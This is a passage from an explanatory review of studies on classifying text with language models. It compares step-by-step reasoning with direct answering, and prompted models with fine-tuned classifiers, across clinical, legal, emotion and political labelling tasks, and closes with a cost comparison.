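Missing knowledge probably explains much of this. The experts rejected studies for reasons such as "wrong population" or "wrong study design", but the prompt contained only the name of the drug group and the question of whether to include the article. A model can reason at length about whether an abstract concerns beta blockers, but it can't work out from that prompt which patients or kinds of trial the reviewers wanted. The classifiers learned this indirectly from the labelled abstracts.

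Proboszcz and Cichosz also put the three most similar labelled abstracts into a direct prompt. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.36 to 0.48, close to the 0.47 for DeBERTa and 0.53 for SciDeBERTa. That measure depends on how well a model ranks the abstracts, not on its cut-off between yes and no. The correlation score did not improve, because the models still gave too many yes answers. A researcher could correct that by choosing a stricter cut-off, but this requires expert-labelled data, as do the examples in the prompt.

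### Clinical notes

Step-by-step reasoning also did poorly on texts that doctors and patients write. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. They compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Asking for reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3, and no model gained more than 2.2 points. Four other pairs of prompts, tested on four models, also gave lower scores with step-by-step reasoning.

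These averages combine classification with information extraction, question answering and summarisation, so the loss on classification alone may be larger or smaller. The reasoning models could reason before giving a bare answer, so for them the study measures only the effect of explicitly asking for steps. The study includes no fine-tuned models.

The loss was greater when the chain of thought was longer, even though the team compared the two prompts on the same notes. It was smaller when the chain mentioned more of the note's medical concepts. Wrong answers also tended to follow chains with many numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt", for platelet count. These are only associations, but they suggest that a model does worse when its reasoning strays from the note.

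To see what went wrong, Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning of four models on three tasks that involved diagnosing patients or predicting their death. o3 flagged unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's replies and 25.4% of Llama 3.3's. A clinical expert checked a sample of 200 cases and confirmed nearly all the errors o3 had flagged.

The audit contains both kinds of problem. Some models treated a condition from the patient's past as a current one. The note has the necessary information, so an instruction to check each condition's date might prevent this error. A false claim about which drugs are dangerous together reflects a gap in knowledge, and a longer chain gives the model more chances to make such claims.

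### Telling a missing procedure from missing knowledge

To find out whether a model lacks the procedure or the knowledge, one can supply each separately and see which changes the labels. *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) does something similar with everyday knowledge. Its method, PREP, uses two separate conversations with the same model. In the first, the model lists facts relevant to the question. The user then pastes those facts into the second, where the model answers.

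They developed it on 100 questions about which of two objects is less likely to share a material with a third. For example, a pencil and a lithium-ion battery both contain graphite, and a model may have learned this about each object but fail to recall it when asked to compare them. They also used 500 questions from each of three published tests. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of three models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

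| Prompt | Shared materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 58.7 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 86.7 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 65.3 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 84.5 |
| Plan-and-solve | 67.0 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 84.8 |
| PREP | 67.7 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 88.3 |

Both step-by-step methods did worse than direct answering on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, while listing facts first did slightly better. Plan-and-solve lost nearly 6 points on CommonsenseQA, which supports the earlier doubt that it beats direct answering there. PREP's gains over direct answering are small, 0.7 to 3.7 points on the published tests, and some may be noise.

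Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did no better than guessing on the shared-materials questions with any prompt. Yu, An and Schubert then gave the models the list of materials, but accuracy barely rose above chance. The models therefore lacked at least a procedure for comparing the materials.

A similar failure appears in medical reasoning. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), six models had to judge what follows from clinical information. Step-by-step prompting raised their average accuracy from 0.196 to 0.226, about one more correct answer on 40 questions. In their written reasons, the models often repeated a percentage or a doctor's opinion from the text without applying the formal criteria, such as comparing a patient's outcome with what would have happened otherwise. "Think step by step" doesn't contain those criteria, and the models did not add them on their own, so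 it would make sense to write them into the prompt.

PREP can bring out only what the model already knows, so it helps when the model has the knowledge but fails to use it. This limit matters more for specialist labels, because the model may not know the criteria for a particular drug review or the decisions that a group of law students reached in their weekly meetings.

The clearest example of such a gap comes from hospital records. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tracked two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, as they learned to predict text. Their reading comprehension improved steadily, but without task-specific training, their predictions of operational outcomes from clinical notes stayed at or below chance. General instruction tuning did not help either, and the models had to learn the connection through fine-tuning on the task. These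 models are small, but the outcomes depend partly on how hospitals work, which a patient's notes may not explain however carefully a model reasons about them.

Most specialist tasks lie somewhere between those two extremes. *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* gives a rough measure of how much relevant knowledge a model can already have. The task was to read a note and label whether a patient still had seizures. The results of Llama 2, an older open model, varied substantially with the prompt, but no prompt matched a fine-tuned clinical version of BERT. The fine-tuned model needed 420 labelled notes to overtake the best prompt, so with fewer notes, Llama 2's general knowledge was more useful than the labelled examples.

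## Emotions, moral judgements and rules with exceptions

A model's general knowledge can make up for a shortage of labelled examples, as it did with the seizure notes, but it can also hinder classification. A large model already associates words such as "anger" and "authority" with certain kinds of text, and a researcher may use those words in a narrower or broader sense. The model then has to rely on the examples in the prompt instead of what it learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) found that adding a written reason to each example of emotions and moral judgements did little for the larger models, although the reasons ought to help by showing what the researcher was looking for.

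### Labels before and after the examples

The team used two sets of Reddit comments. In GoEmotions, annotators had marked comments with 27 emotions, which the team merged into seven groups (admiration, anger, fear, joy, optimism, sadness and surprise). In the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, annotators had marked six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). A comment can have several labels or none. People can reasonably disagree about the labels, so the answer key combines several annotators' judgements.

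The team tested six models on 100 comments from each set: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The direct prompts contained 5, 25 or 45 labelled comments. The few-shot CoT prompts contained 5 or 15 comments, each with a reason written by an expert.

Chochlakis and colleagues compared two sets of labels to see how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt. The prior is the set the model gives when nothing in the prompt shows how the annotators labelled comments. The posterior is the set it gives after seeing real examples. If the examples work, the posterior should move away from the prior and towards the annotators' labels.

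To measure the prior, the team shuffled the examples so that each comment appeared with labels and a reason from other comments. The examples still showed the format and which labels tend to occur together, but not which comments deserve which labels. An empty prompt would be a poor way to measure the prior because it would not give the model the list of labels or the reply format.

They measured the similarity of two sets of labels with F1 and with the Jaccard score, which is the number of labels the sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If a model's prior for a comment is anger and sadness, and its posterior is anger and surprise, the sets share one label out of three, so their Jaccard score is 0.33.

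### What the experts' reasons changed

On the moral labels, few-shot CoT did no better than direct answering, and both did poorly. On the emotion labels, the smallest model improved a lot with reasons, but the best models barely changed. This fits the average gain of under a point that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic.

The larger models' posteriors were also closer to their priors than to the annotators' labels. With 15 real examples and 15 expert reasons in the prompt, Llama 3 and the GPT models labelled comments much as they did when the reasons were shuffled. Shuffling changed the less capable models' labels more.

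Closeness to the prior is weaker evidence than it seems. When a model runs twice on similar prompts, its answers will probably match each other better than they match those of a group of people, even if it has learned something from the examples. Stronger evidence is that the real reasons barely improved the larger models' accuracy.

Two experts also judged whether the reasons in the models' replies were plausible and relevant to the comment, and whether the labels followed from the reasons. They did not judge whether the labels were right. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed each check.

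| Model and examples | Labels | Plausible reasons | Labels follow from reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, real | Moral | 99 | 87 |
| GPT-4o mini, shuffled | Moral | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini, real | Emotion | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini, shuffled | Emotion | 89 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B, real | Moral | 92 | 91 |
| Llama 3 70B, real | Emotion | 90 | 98 |

After reading nonsensical examples, GPT-4o mini still wrote plausible reasons for 89% of the emotion comments, evidently by drawing on prior knowledge of emotions. The models also routinely missed sarcasm while writing sensible explanations of the literal meaning. A good explanation is therefore little evidence that a model is applying the researcher's definition.

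The 48% for moral labels shows a weakness in the method. Shuffled examples can teach a model that labels don't have to follow from the reasons given, so the "prior" they produce may partly reflect the model's confusion.

### One annotator instead of a majority

Subjective questions have no single correct answer, so the labels themselves may be at fault. If one annotator's view prevails on the first comment and another's on the second, the examples follow no single rule, and a model has good reason to treat them as noise. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with the same six models in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*. They kept the comments and their order fixed and used the labels of one annotator at a time.

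The combined labels were among the hardest to match. With 45 examples and direct answering, they ranked at the 22nd percentile on average among the six or seven label sets in each comparison. On two of the three measures, five of the six models did much better with the best-matching annotator's labels than with the combined ones. This is a best case, though, because the team picked that annotator after seeing the scores.

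One annotator of the moral comments clearly tended to choose "authority" more often than the others, even when a comment mentioned only one authority figure. The team stated this habit in the reasons it wrote for the examples. It chose "equality" at random for comparison. The table shows the resulting F1 scores, averaged over the six models.

| Label | Prompt | Shuffled examples | Real examples |
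|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Direct answering | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Authority | Few-shot CoT | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Equality | Direct answering | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Equality | Few-shot CoT | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The score for "authority" rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Models can therefore learn from examples when the pattern is consistent, and stating the pattern may help a little more. But 0.32 is a poor score for such a simple pattern, and the scores varied widely between runs.

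Noise in the combined labels can't be the whole explanation either, because a small fine-tuned model based on BERT learned to predict them better than any of the prompted models did. The labels must therefore contain a pattern. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as task complexity, also matter a lot.

### Codebooks that depart from everyday usage

A codebook can depart from ordinary usage, as that annotator did. In everyday English, "formal" describes an official tone, which fits nearly every paragraph the Supreme Court publishes, but Llewellyn's sense is much narrower. A strong prior for the everyday meaning could be one reason GPT-4 applied the label far too often when it had only the definitions, though nobody has tested this.

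A larger model won't necessarily solve the problem, because the larger models changed least in response to examples. It may help to state outright how a label departs from its usual meaning, for instance by telling the model that an official tone doesn't make a passage formal.

Researchers can also run the shuffling test themselves on a few hundred expert-labelled passages. If a prompt with shuffled labels scores as well as one with the correct labels, the model is not learning the categories from the examples.

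It is unclear how far the emotion results apply to codebooks. The experiments varied the examples but not the written definitions, and Chochlakis and colleagues say that results may differ on datasets with stricter annotation manuals.

### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

Writing out reasons mostly failed to help with emotions and moral judgements. To find tasks on which it does harm, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six tasks from psychology that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. They suggest that language may limit models and people in similar ways, without claiming that models think like people.

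| Task | Why verbal thinking hurts people | Effect of written steps on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | They recognise patterns that they can't describe | Worse for 7 of 8 models |
| Recognising a face | They describe single features, but recognition depends on how the features are arranged | Worse for all 6 |
| Learning labels that follow a rule with exceptions | They look for a general rule | Worse for all 3 |
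| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | Mixed, with some very large gains |
| Matching water levels in tilted glasses | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four flats | They can't keep all the facts in mind | Mostly better |

The face test uses images, so it is weak evidence about labelling text, but the drop in accuracy was consistent. GPT-4o picked the matching face 64.0% of the time when it answered directly and 51.2% when it wrote out steps. In the original human experiment, people who had first described the face scored 38%, compared with 64% for those who had not.

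### A rule with two exceptions

The vehicle task is the closest of the six to applying a codebook. A model classifies ten vehicles, one at a time, as class A or class B. It receives the correct class after each guess, and all its earlier guesses and corrections stay in the prompt. It then repeats the same ten in a new order until it gets all ten right or completes 15 passes.

Each vehicle has a unique licence plate, three irrelevant features (such as the number of doors) and a descriptor that suggests a cold or warm climate. Cold usually means class A and warm usually means class B, but two of the ten vehicles break the rule. One of the lists looks like this:

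| Licence plate | Descriptor | Correct class | Class by the climate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A | A |
| B34EFG | Made in Norway | A | A |
| C45HIJ | Used in mountain climbing | A | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A | **B** |
| E67NOP | Has treads | A | A |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | B | **A** |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B | B |
| H90WXY | Has wheels | B | B |
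| J12ZAB | Lightly insulated | B | B |
| K23CDE | Used on safaris | B | B |

When D56KLM comes up on the second pass, a model that writes out steps might correctly note that jungles are hot and that warm-climate vehicles have mostly been class B, and then wrongly answer B. The prompt already contains the same plate with its correct class, A, so a model can find the answer just by matching the plate. The climate rule gets eight out of ten right on every pass, while matching plates gets all ten right from the second pass on.

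The results fit this account. The table shows the average number of passes that each model needed over 240 lists.

| Model | Direct answering | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it got stuck at about eight correct out of ten and often never learned the whole list. It did slightly better with steps than without on the first pass, when it had not yet seen any of the vehicles and the climate rule was the best available guess. In one printed reply, it discussed the descriptor, transmission, seat covers and doors in turn but left out the licence plate.

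Liu and colleagues then replaced the plates with a plate type, 0 for every class A vehicle and 1 for every class B vehicle, so that a simple rule without exceptions was available. GPT-4o needed an average of 1.84 passes to learn the list when it answered directly, but with written steps it failed to learn it within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. Besides favouring general rules over exceptions when it writes out its reasons, the model seems to prefer a rule that makes sense, such as one about climate, to an arbitrary one that works better.

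More specific instructions removed the problem. Told only to focus on the plate, GPT-4o learned the list in 11 of 30 trials with written steps. When told to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions, it got every list right on the second pass, whether or not it wrote out steps. But the researchers could write those instructions only because they already knew which feature mattered.

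New documents have no equivalent of the licence plates in the vehicle experiment, so remembering old labels won't help a model classify them. A codebook's exceptions, however, usually have reasons behind them and can be written down. A model that labels a court's paragraph formal because the paragraph relies on precedent, without checking whether it interprets a statute, makes the same mistake as one that puts the jungle vehicle in class B. Based on the vehicle experiment, it may help to tell the model to check the listed exceptions before it applies the general definition.

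### Letter strings and the 36-point fall

The study's best-known number comes from its letter-string task. Each hidden pattern is a small network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string fits the pattern if a path from the start to the end spells it. The model saw 15 strings that fit and then judged whether a new one did. Half of the new strings fit, and the other half had one letter changed.

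On 4,400 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 65.9% to 57.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 65.9% to 67.7%, but the gain was not significant.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 questions. GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0% on the same sample, a difference of 36.3 points, as the abstract reports. Liu and colleagues compared two different models because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. The models also differ in their training, so either the training or the reasoning could explain the gap.

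Another experiment in the paper helps to separate these explanations. GPT-4o scored 62.5% with written steps on 440 questions, which appear to be the same sample because its direct score there is also 94.0%. Writing out steps therefore lowered its score by 31.5 points, to only 4.8 points above o1-preview, so most of the 36.3-point gap probably comes from the reasoning. The sample also exaggerates the loss, because GPT-4o lost only 23.1 points on the full set.

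Better reasoning methods recovered little of the lost accuracy. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write five separate lines of reasoning and vote for the best, it scored 64.6% on the sample. It scored 68.4% when told to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a good strategy for these patterns. The loss disappeared only when the patterns were so simple that the model got every question right with or without reasoning.

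### The tasks where the effect was mixed

In the contradiction task, a model reads "If A, then it is always the case that B" and then either "A, but it is not the case that B" or simply "It is not the case that B". Only the first of these contradicts the opening statement. On one of the three sets of statements, written steps raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2%, little better than guessing, to 93.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without written steps, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. People in the original study had no training in logic, whereas the models were trained on a great deal of it.

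In the flat-choosing task, each of the four options had 80 features, and the best flat was the one with the highest average rating over its features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from written steps, depending on how close the options were. GPT-4o gained 7 points when the best flat was clearly better, but lost one or two when the choice was closer. Llama 3.1 often failed to give an answer after writing out its steps. Because the task was largely a sum, the gains fit the earlier finding that written steps mainly help a model carry out calculations.

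The psychology experiments therefore predicted a loss for models in only three of six tasks. Liu and colleagues still show that using such experiments to choose tasks finds failures better than picking tasks at random. They compared their 50 results with random samples from Sprague and colleagues' 378 results, and none of the 100,000 samples had as large an average loss. This comparison overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and many of the same models. It also doesn't measure how common such tasks are.

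### Newer models, with reasoning on and off

In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models also did badly at finding hidden rules. Models read transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and had to work out the rules, some normal and some invented. One invented poker rule was that five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. Most models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.

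The objection about o1-preview applies more strongly here. The DeepSeek reasoning model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the judge of the answers. Jin and colleagues did get better results by guiding how the reasoning models broke up the problem and limiting how much they wrote.

Many developers now let users switch a model's reasoning on or off, which allows a fairer comparison. No one seems to have published a rerun of the emotion or vehicle experiments on such models, but several studies have tried related tasks.

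*PerSo* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen-3.5 on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Reasoning lowered accuracy in judging people's beliefs by 1.5 to 2.5 points. These losses are small enough to be noise, although all three models showed one. Reasoning also lowered the 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy in judging intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. But on another kind of judgement, for which the text gives less explicit evidence, reasoning raised that model's score from 35.75% to 41.25% and the largest model's from 41.0% to 48.75%.

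Results on more mechanical tasks also vary by model. On letter-string tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026), reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at testing for palindromes but made no real difference to Gemma4-31B. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classes as pattern matching. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that reasoning significantly harms the Qwen3 models on its simpler questions, though it slows them down. Large losses like GPT-4o's on letter strings therefore seem uncommon in these newer comparisons.

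Reasoning changes few verdicts on moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios. Switching from little or no reasoning to light reasoning changed the yes/no verdict in 1–9% of scenarios and the ethical theory the model named as its basis in 9–19%. Some of this is chance, because when a model answered three times with the same settings, its verdict varied on up to 7 scenarios and its theory on 4 to 22.

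Reasoning also brought the models slightly closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. But Madur selected those scenarios because the models disagreed, so agreement would probably have increased somewhat on a second run even without reasoning. The scenarios have no human labels, so nobody can tell whether the changed verdicts were better.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined questions about what other people know or believe, and found that long reasoning tended to go with wrong answers. That may be partly because hard questions lead to longer reasoning. The paper also found that models often started from the options and looked for a way to justify one of them. They were less likely to choose a wrong option if they had to work out their own answer before matching it to one. In a labelling task, a researcher could similarly have the model describe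 how a passage argues before it chooses a category.

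## Prompted models against fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuned models clearly beat prompted ones on the Supreme Court paragraphs and the Texas court sentences. Those are only two legal tasks, and researchers with other categories need to know how often fine-tuning wins and how many labelled examples it takes. Since 2024, several teams have compared the two methods across many tasks. The outcome depends largely on whether a model can apply a label from its name alone.

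### Two comparisons from 2024

Edwards and Camacho-Collados compared prompted and fine-tuned models on 16 datasets, ranging from tweets and news articles to EU legislation and medical abstracts. They prompted Flan-T5 (780 million parameters) and two Llama models (7 billion each) with either no examples or one example per label. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, once on one example per label and once on the full training sets, most of which contained thousands of texts.

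With one example per label, prompting did better. Flan-T5 had an average micro F1 of 0.463, compared with 0.338 for RoBERTa-large, the best fine-tuned model. With the full training sets, which contain thousands of labeled examples, RoBERTa-large reached 0.727. The study tested no training set sizes in between, so it is unclear how many examples fine-tuning needs to outperform prompting.

On IMDB film reviews, Flan-T5 scored 0.948 without examples in the prompt, close to RoBERTa-large's 0.955. But Flan-T5's developers had already trained it on those reviews. On most of the other datasets, it trailed the best fine-tuned model by about 0.25. A high score on a public benchmark may therefore partly reflect earlier training on the same texts.

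Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, tested stronger prompted models on four political tasks. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for only a label, without giving examples, and fine-tuned five small models with 125 to 435 million parameters. The table shows the macro F1 of the best prompted model and the best fine-tuned model.

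| Task | Always the largest class | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news (two labels) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court (two labels) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Anger in German political texts (two labels) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU (three labels) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

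Bucher and Martini conclude that prompting works for common tasks such as sentiment but not for specialised ones. The last three rows are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the prompts had avoidable faults.

On the anger task, the three prompted models were right only 15–20% of the time. This is so far below chance that the models could probably tell the two classes apart but the labels were swapped. The order of the labels in the prompt may be the cause. The dataset codes angry texts as 1 and the rest as 0, but the prompt lists "Angry" before "Non-Angry", whereas the other two-label prompts list the label coded 0 first. A program that numbered the labels in the order listed would have swapped them. If this conjecture is right, the prompted models' accuracy was actually 80–85%, much closer to the fine-tuned models' 87–89%.

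The prompt for the Kavanaugh tweets asks for the attitude "towards the given text" and never mentions Kavanaugh. A tweet that angrily attacks Kavanaugh's opponents supports the nomination, but nothing in the prompt would lead a model to label it positive. In the EU task, the middle category covers criticism of EU policy and calls for reform, and contains 83% of the texts. The prompt names that category "Pro-Leave demands", although a party can call for reform without wanting to leave.

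That leaves economic news as the fairest comparison, and there GPT-4 trailed the best fine-tuned model by 6 points of macro F1. The fine-tuned models were tested on only 200 texts, so even this gap is uncertain.

### Small models against GPT-4 on specialised texts

*Classifier Language Models* (Krishnan, Wang and Kong, 2025) compares GPT-4 with fine-tuned models on four specialised tasks and on film reviews. The paper mainly tests a new fine-tuning method that adds common phrases from the task to the model's vocabulary and trains only the most sensitive 5–20% of its weights. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 or 2 points on most tasks. The table omits it and shows F1 scores for ordinary fine-tuning of the largest and smallest BERT models in the study.

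| Task | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, 10 examples | BERT-small, fine-tuned | BERT-large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news articles | 0.544 | 0.654 | 0.816 | 0.892 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 0.636 | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| Purposes of citations in research papers | 0.525 | 0.557 | 0.682 | 0.723 |
| Relations between scientific terms | 0.443 | 0.505 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
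| Film reviews | 0.974 | 0.931 | 0.892 | 0.934 |

Even the smallest BERT model beat GPT-4 on all four specialised tasks when GPT-4 was given 10 examples. On film reviews, GPT-4 did best without any examples, and with 10 it only matched BERT-large.

Unlike judging whether a review is favourable, classifying a citation's purpose requires a codebook, because a researcher has to choose the list of purposes and define the boundaries between them. Ten examples improved GPT-4's results on all four specialised tasks, presumably by showing it some such boundaries, but it still scored 7 to 29 points below BERT-large. GPT-4 may also have seen many of the film reviews in training, as Flan-T5 had.

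### Whether the gap has closed

GPT-4 is now old, and comparisons from 2026 give different results on some tasks. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the sentiment of 3,189 sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. With three labels and no examples, it scored a macro F1 of 0.896 on the test sentences. The best encoder, trained on 2,235 labelled sentences, scored 0.877, and the difference could be due to chance.

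On a five-point scale, Claude scored 0.838 and the best encoder scored 0.734. The training set had only 14 sentences that both annotators labeled strongly negative and 43 that both labeled strongly positive, too few for an encoder to learn those labels well. A prompted model doesn't need examples of a rare label if it can already interpret the label correctly.

However, the test was easier than real labelling because Baral and colleagues dropped 1,704 sentences whose polarity the two annotators disagreed on. In most of these, one annotator called the sentence neutral and the other didn't. Annotators need a rule for these borderline cases, which the benchmark hardly tests.

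Fine-tuned models were still ahead of prompted ones on specialist labels in 2026. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* reports that fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 0.8 billion parameters beat a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol on every criterion in labelling grammar concepts. The lead was largest when a model had to name the right concept, mark the exact words and judge whether the learner had used them correctly. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model gave unreadable replies on at least three-quarters of the texts, so the training, not the type of model, made the difference.

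In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, three fine-tuned models classified 2,000 reports of violent conflict with 73–80% accuracy. ConfliBERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, was the most accurate. The best commercial model, Gemini Flash, reached 66% without examples in its prompt. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar lead for fine-tuned models in sorting Reddit replies to misinformation, mostly because prompted models were bad at recognising replies that expressed belief in it.

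*VRLLM* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other recent models on records of financial transactions. GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models, but the study still found supervised training necessary for fine-grained scores. The data were tables, not prose, so the result is weak evidence about how well models read court opinions.

### Forty-six test sets

The broadest recent evidence comes from decision models, which only score a list of options. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the methods of 24 papers from language-processing conferences with one such model, Jev. They wrote the questions from each paper's label definitions and kept its test data and scoring, giving 46 English test sets.

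Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These included all eight test sets where the published method had not been trained on the paper's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had.

The number of labels mattered too. Jev matched the published method on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. On a legal task like LAMUS, in which each sentence gets one of seven roles, Jev's macro F1 was 52.0, compared with 77.0 for the trained model. Decision models from three other companies showed much the same pattern. None of these models can write out steps, so the study compares fine-tuning only with direct answering.

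Šuppa and Kopčan looked for the main cause on each of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. On 18 of them, it was a labeling convention that the label's name doesn't reveal. In a dataset of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the superiority of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. A language model drafted these explanations and one of the two researchers checked them, so the count is approximate.

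If missing conventions cause the errors, writing them into the prompt should help. Šuppa and Kopčan added 65 sentences stating such conventions and gained 2.5 points. The improvement is real but small, and the sentences came from a search that used labelled examples.

### What 500 labels add

For 13 of the comparisons, the team had 500 labelled texts for training, plus a validation set, and tried three ways of using them. These included fine-tuning an encoder and applying LoRA to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

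The remaining approach left Jev's weights unchanged. A program rewrote the questions many times and kept the versions whose answers best predicted the labels. A small statistical model then used the answers to choose the final label. The table shows the median share of the gap between the plain prompt and each paper's method that each approach closed.

| Use of the 500 labels | Share of the gap closed |
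|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% |
| Optimised questions for Jev | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% |

Fine-tuning the larger model worked best. Optimised questions did about as well as an encoder, and the median search cost $1.66, so someone with 500 labels can make good use of them without training a language model. But all three methods relied on labels. Without any, the median score was 86% of the published score.

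### When fine-tuning overtakes a prompt

Few studies report how many labelled examples fine-tuning needs before it starts to outperform prompting. Bucher and Martini trained RoBERTa-large on 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 texts from each of their four tasks. It outperformed their zero-shot baseline on every task when trained on more than 200 texts, and the gains levelled off after about 500.

That baseline was BART, a model with 407 million parameters that scored 0.80 on economic news, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4. Fine-tuned classifiers need more labels to overtake a better prompted model. On the seizure notes, a clinical BERT needed 420 labels to pass Llama 2. On the Nepali sentences, an encoder trained on 224 sentences scored 0.833 and one trained on all 2,235 scored 0.877, but neither passed Claude Opus 5.5. A few hundred labels is therefore a fair guess for a specialist task, but on a task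 with plain labels, a fine-tuned classifier may now not overtake the best prompted model with any number of labels.

A few hundred labels can also be too few for a rare class. If 12% of paragraphs are formal, as in the Supreme Court data, a random sample of 200 contains about 24 formal ones.

### Labelling costs against reasoning costs

Labelling training texts is a one-time expense, but a prompted model's written reasoning costs money for every text it classifies. If two annotators each spend three minutes on a text and earn $40 an hour, labelling 500 texts takes 50 hours and costs $2,000, and labelling 2,000 texts costs $8,000.

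If a model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per text at $10 per million tokens, the reasoning costs 2 cents a text. These figures are invented, but the length is realistic. Baral and colleagues switched off reasoning in their Qwen models because it produced thousands of tokens for each sentence.

The table compares these costs with two measured prices. Claude Opus 5 cost $5.04 per 1,000 texts on one annotation task in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), and Jev cost a median of $0.05 per 1,000.

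| Method | 10,000 texts | 100,000 texts | 1 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 labels and a fine-tuned encoder | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2,000 labels and a fine-tuned encoder | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Long written reasoning | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Claude Opus 5, measured price | $50 | $504 | $5,040 |
| Jev, measured price | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |

The first two rows leave out the cost of running the encoder, which is small. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that fine-tuned encoders cost one to two orders of magnitude less to run than prompted models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

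Under these assumptions, labeling 500 examples saves money only above 100,000 texts, and labeling 2,000 only above 400,000. Many research projects are smaller than that. The Supreme Court study drew on about 16,000 opinions, and long reasoning about one paragraph from each would cost about $320. For a project of that size, saving money is seldom a good reason to label a training set, and accuracy is a better one. A company that classifies millions of messages a day has both reasons.

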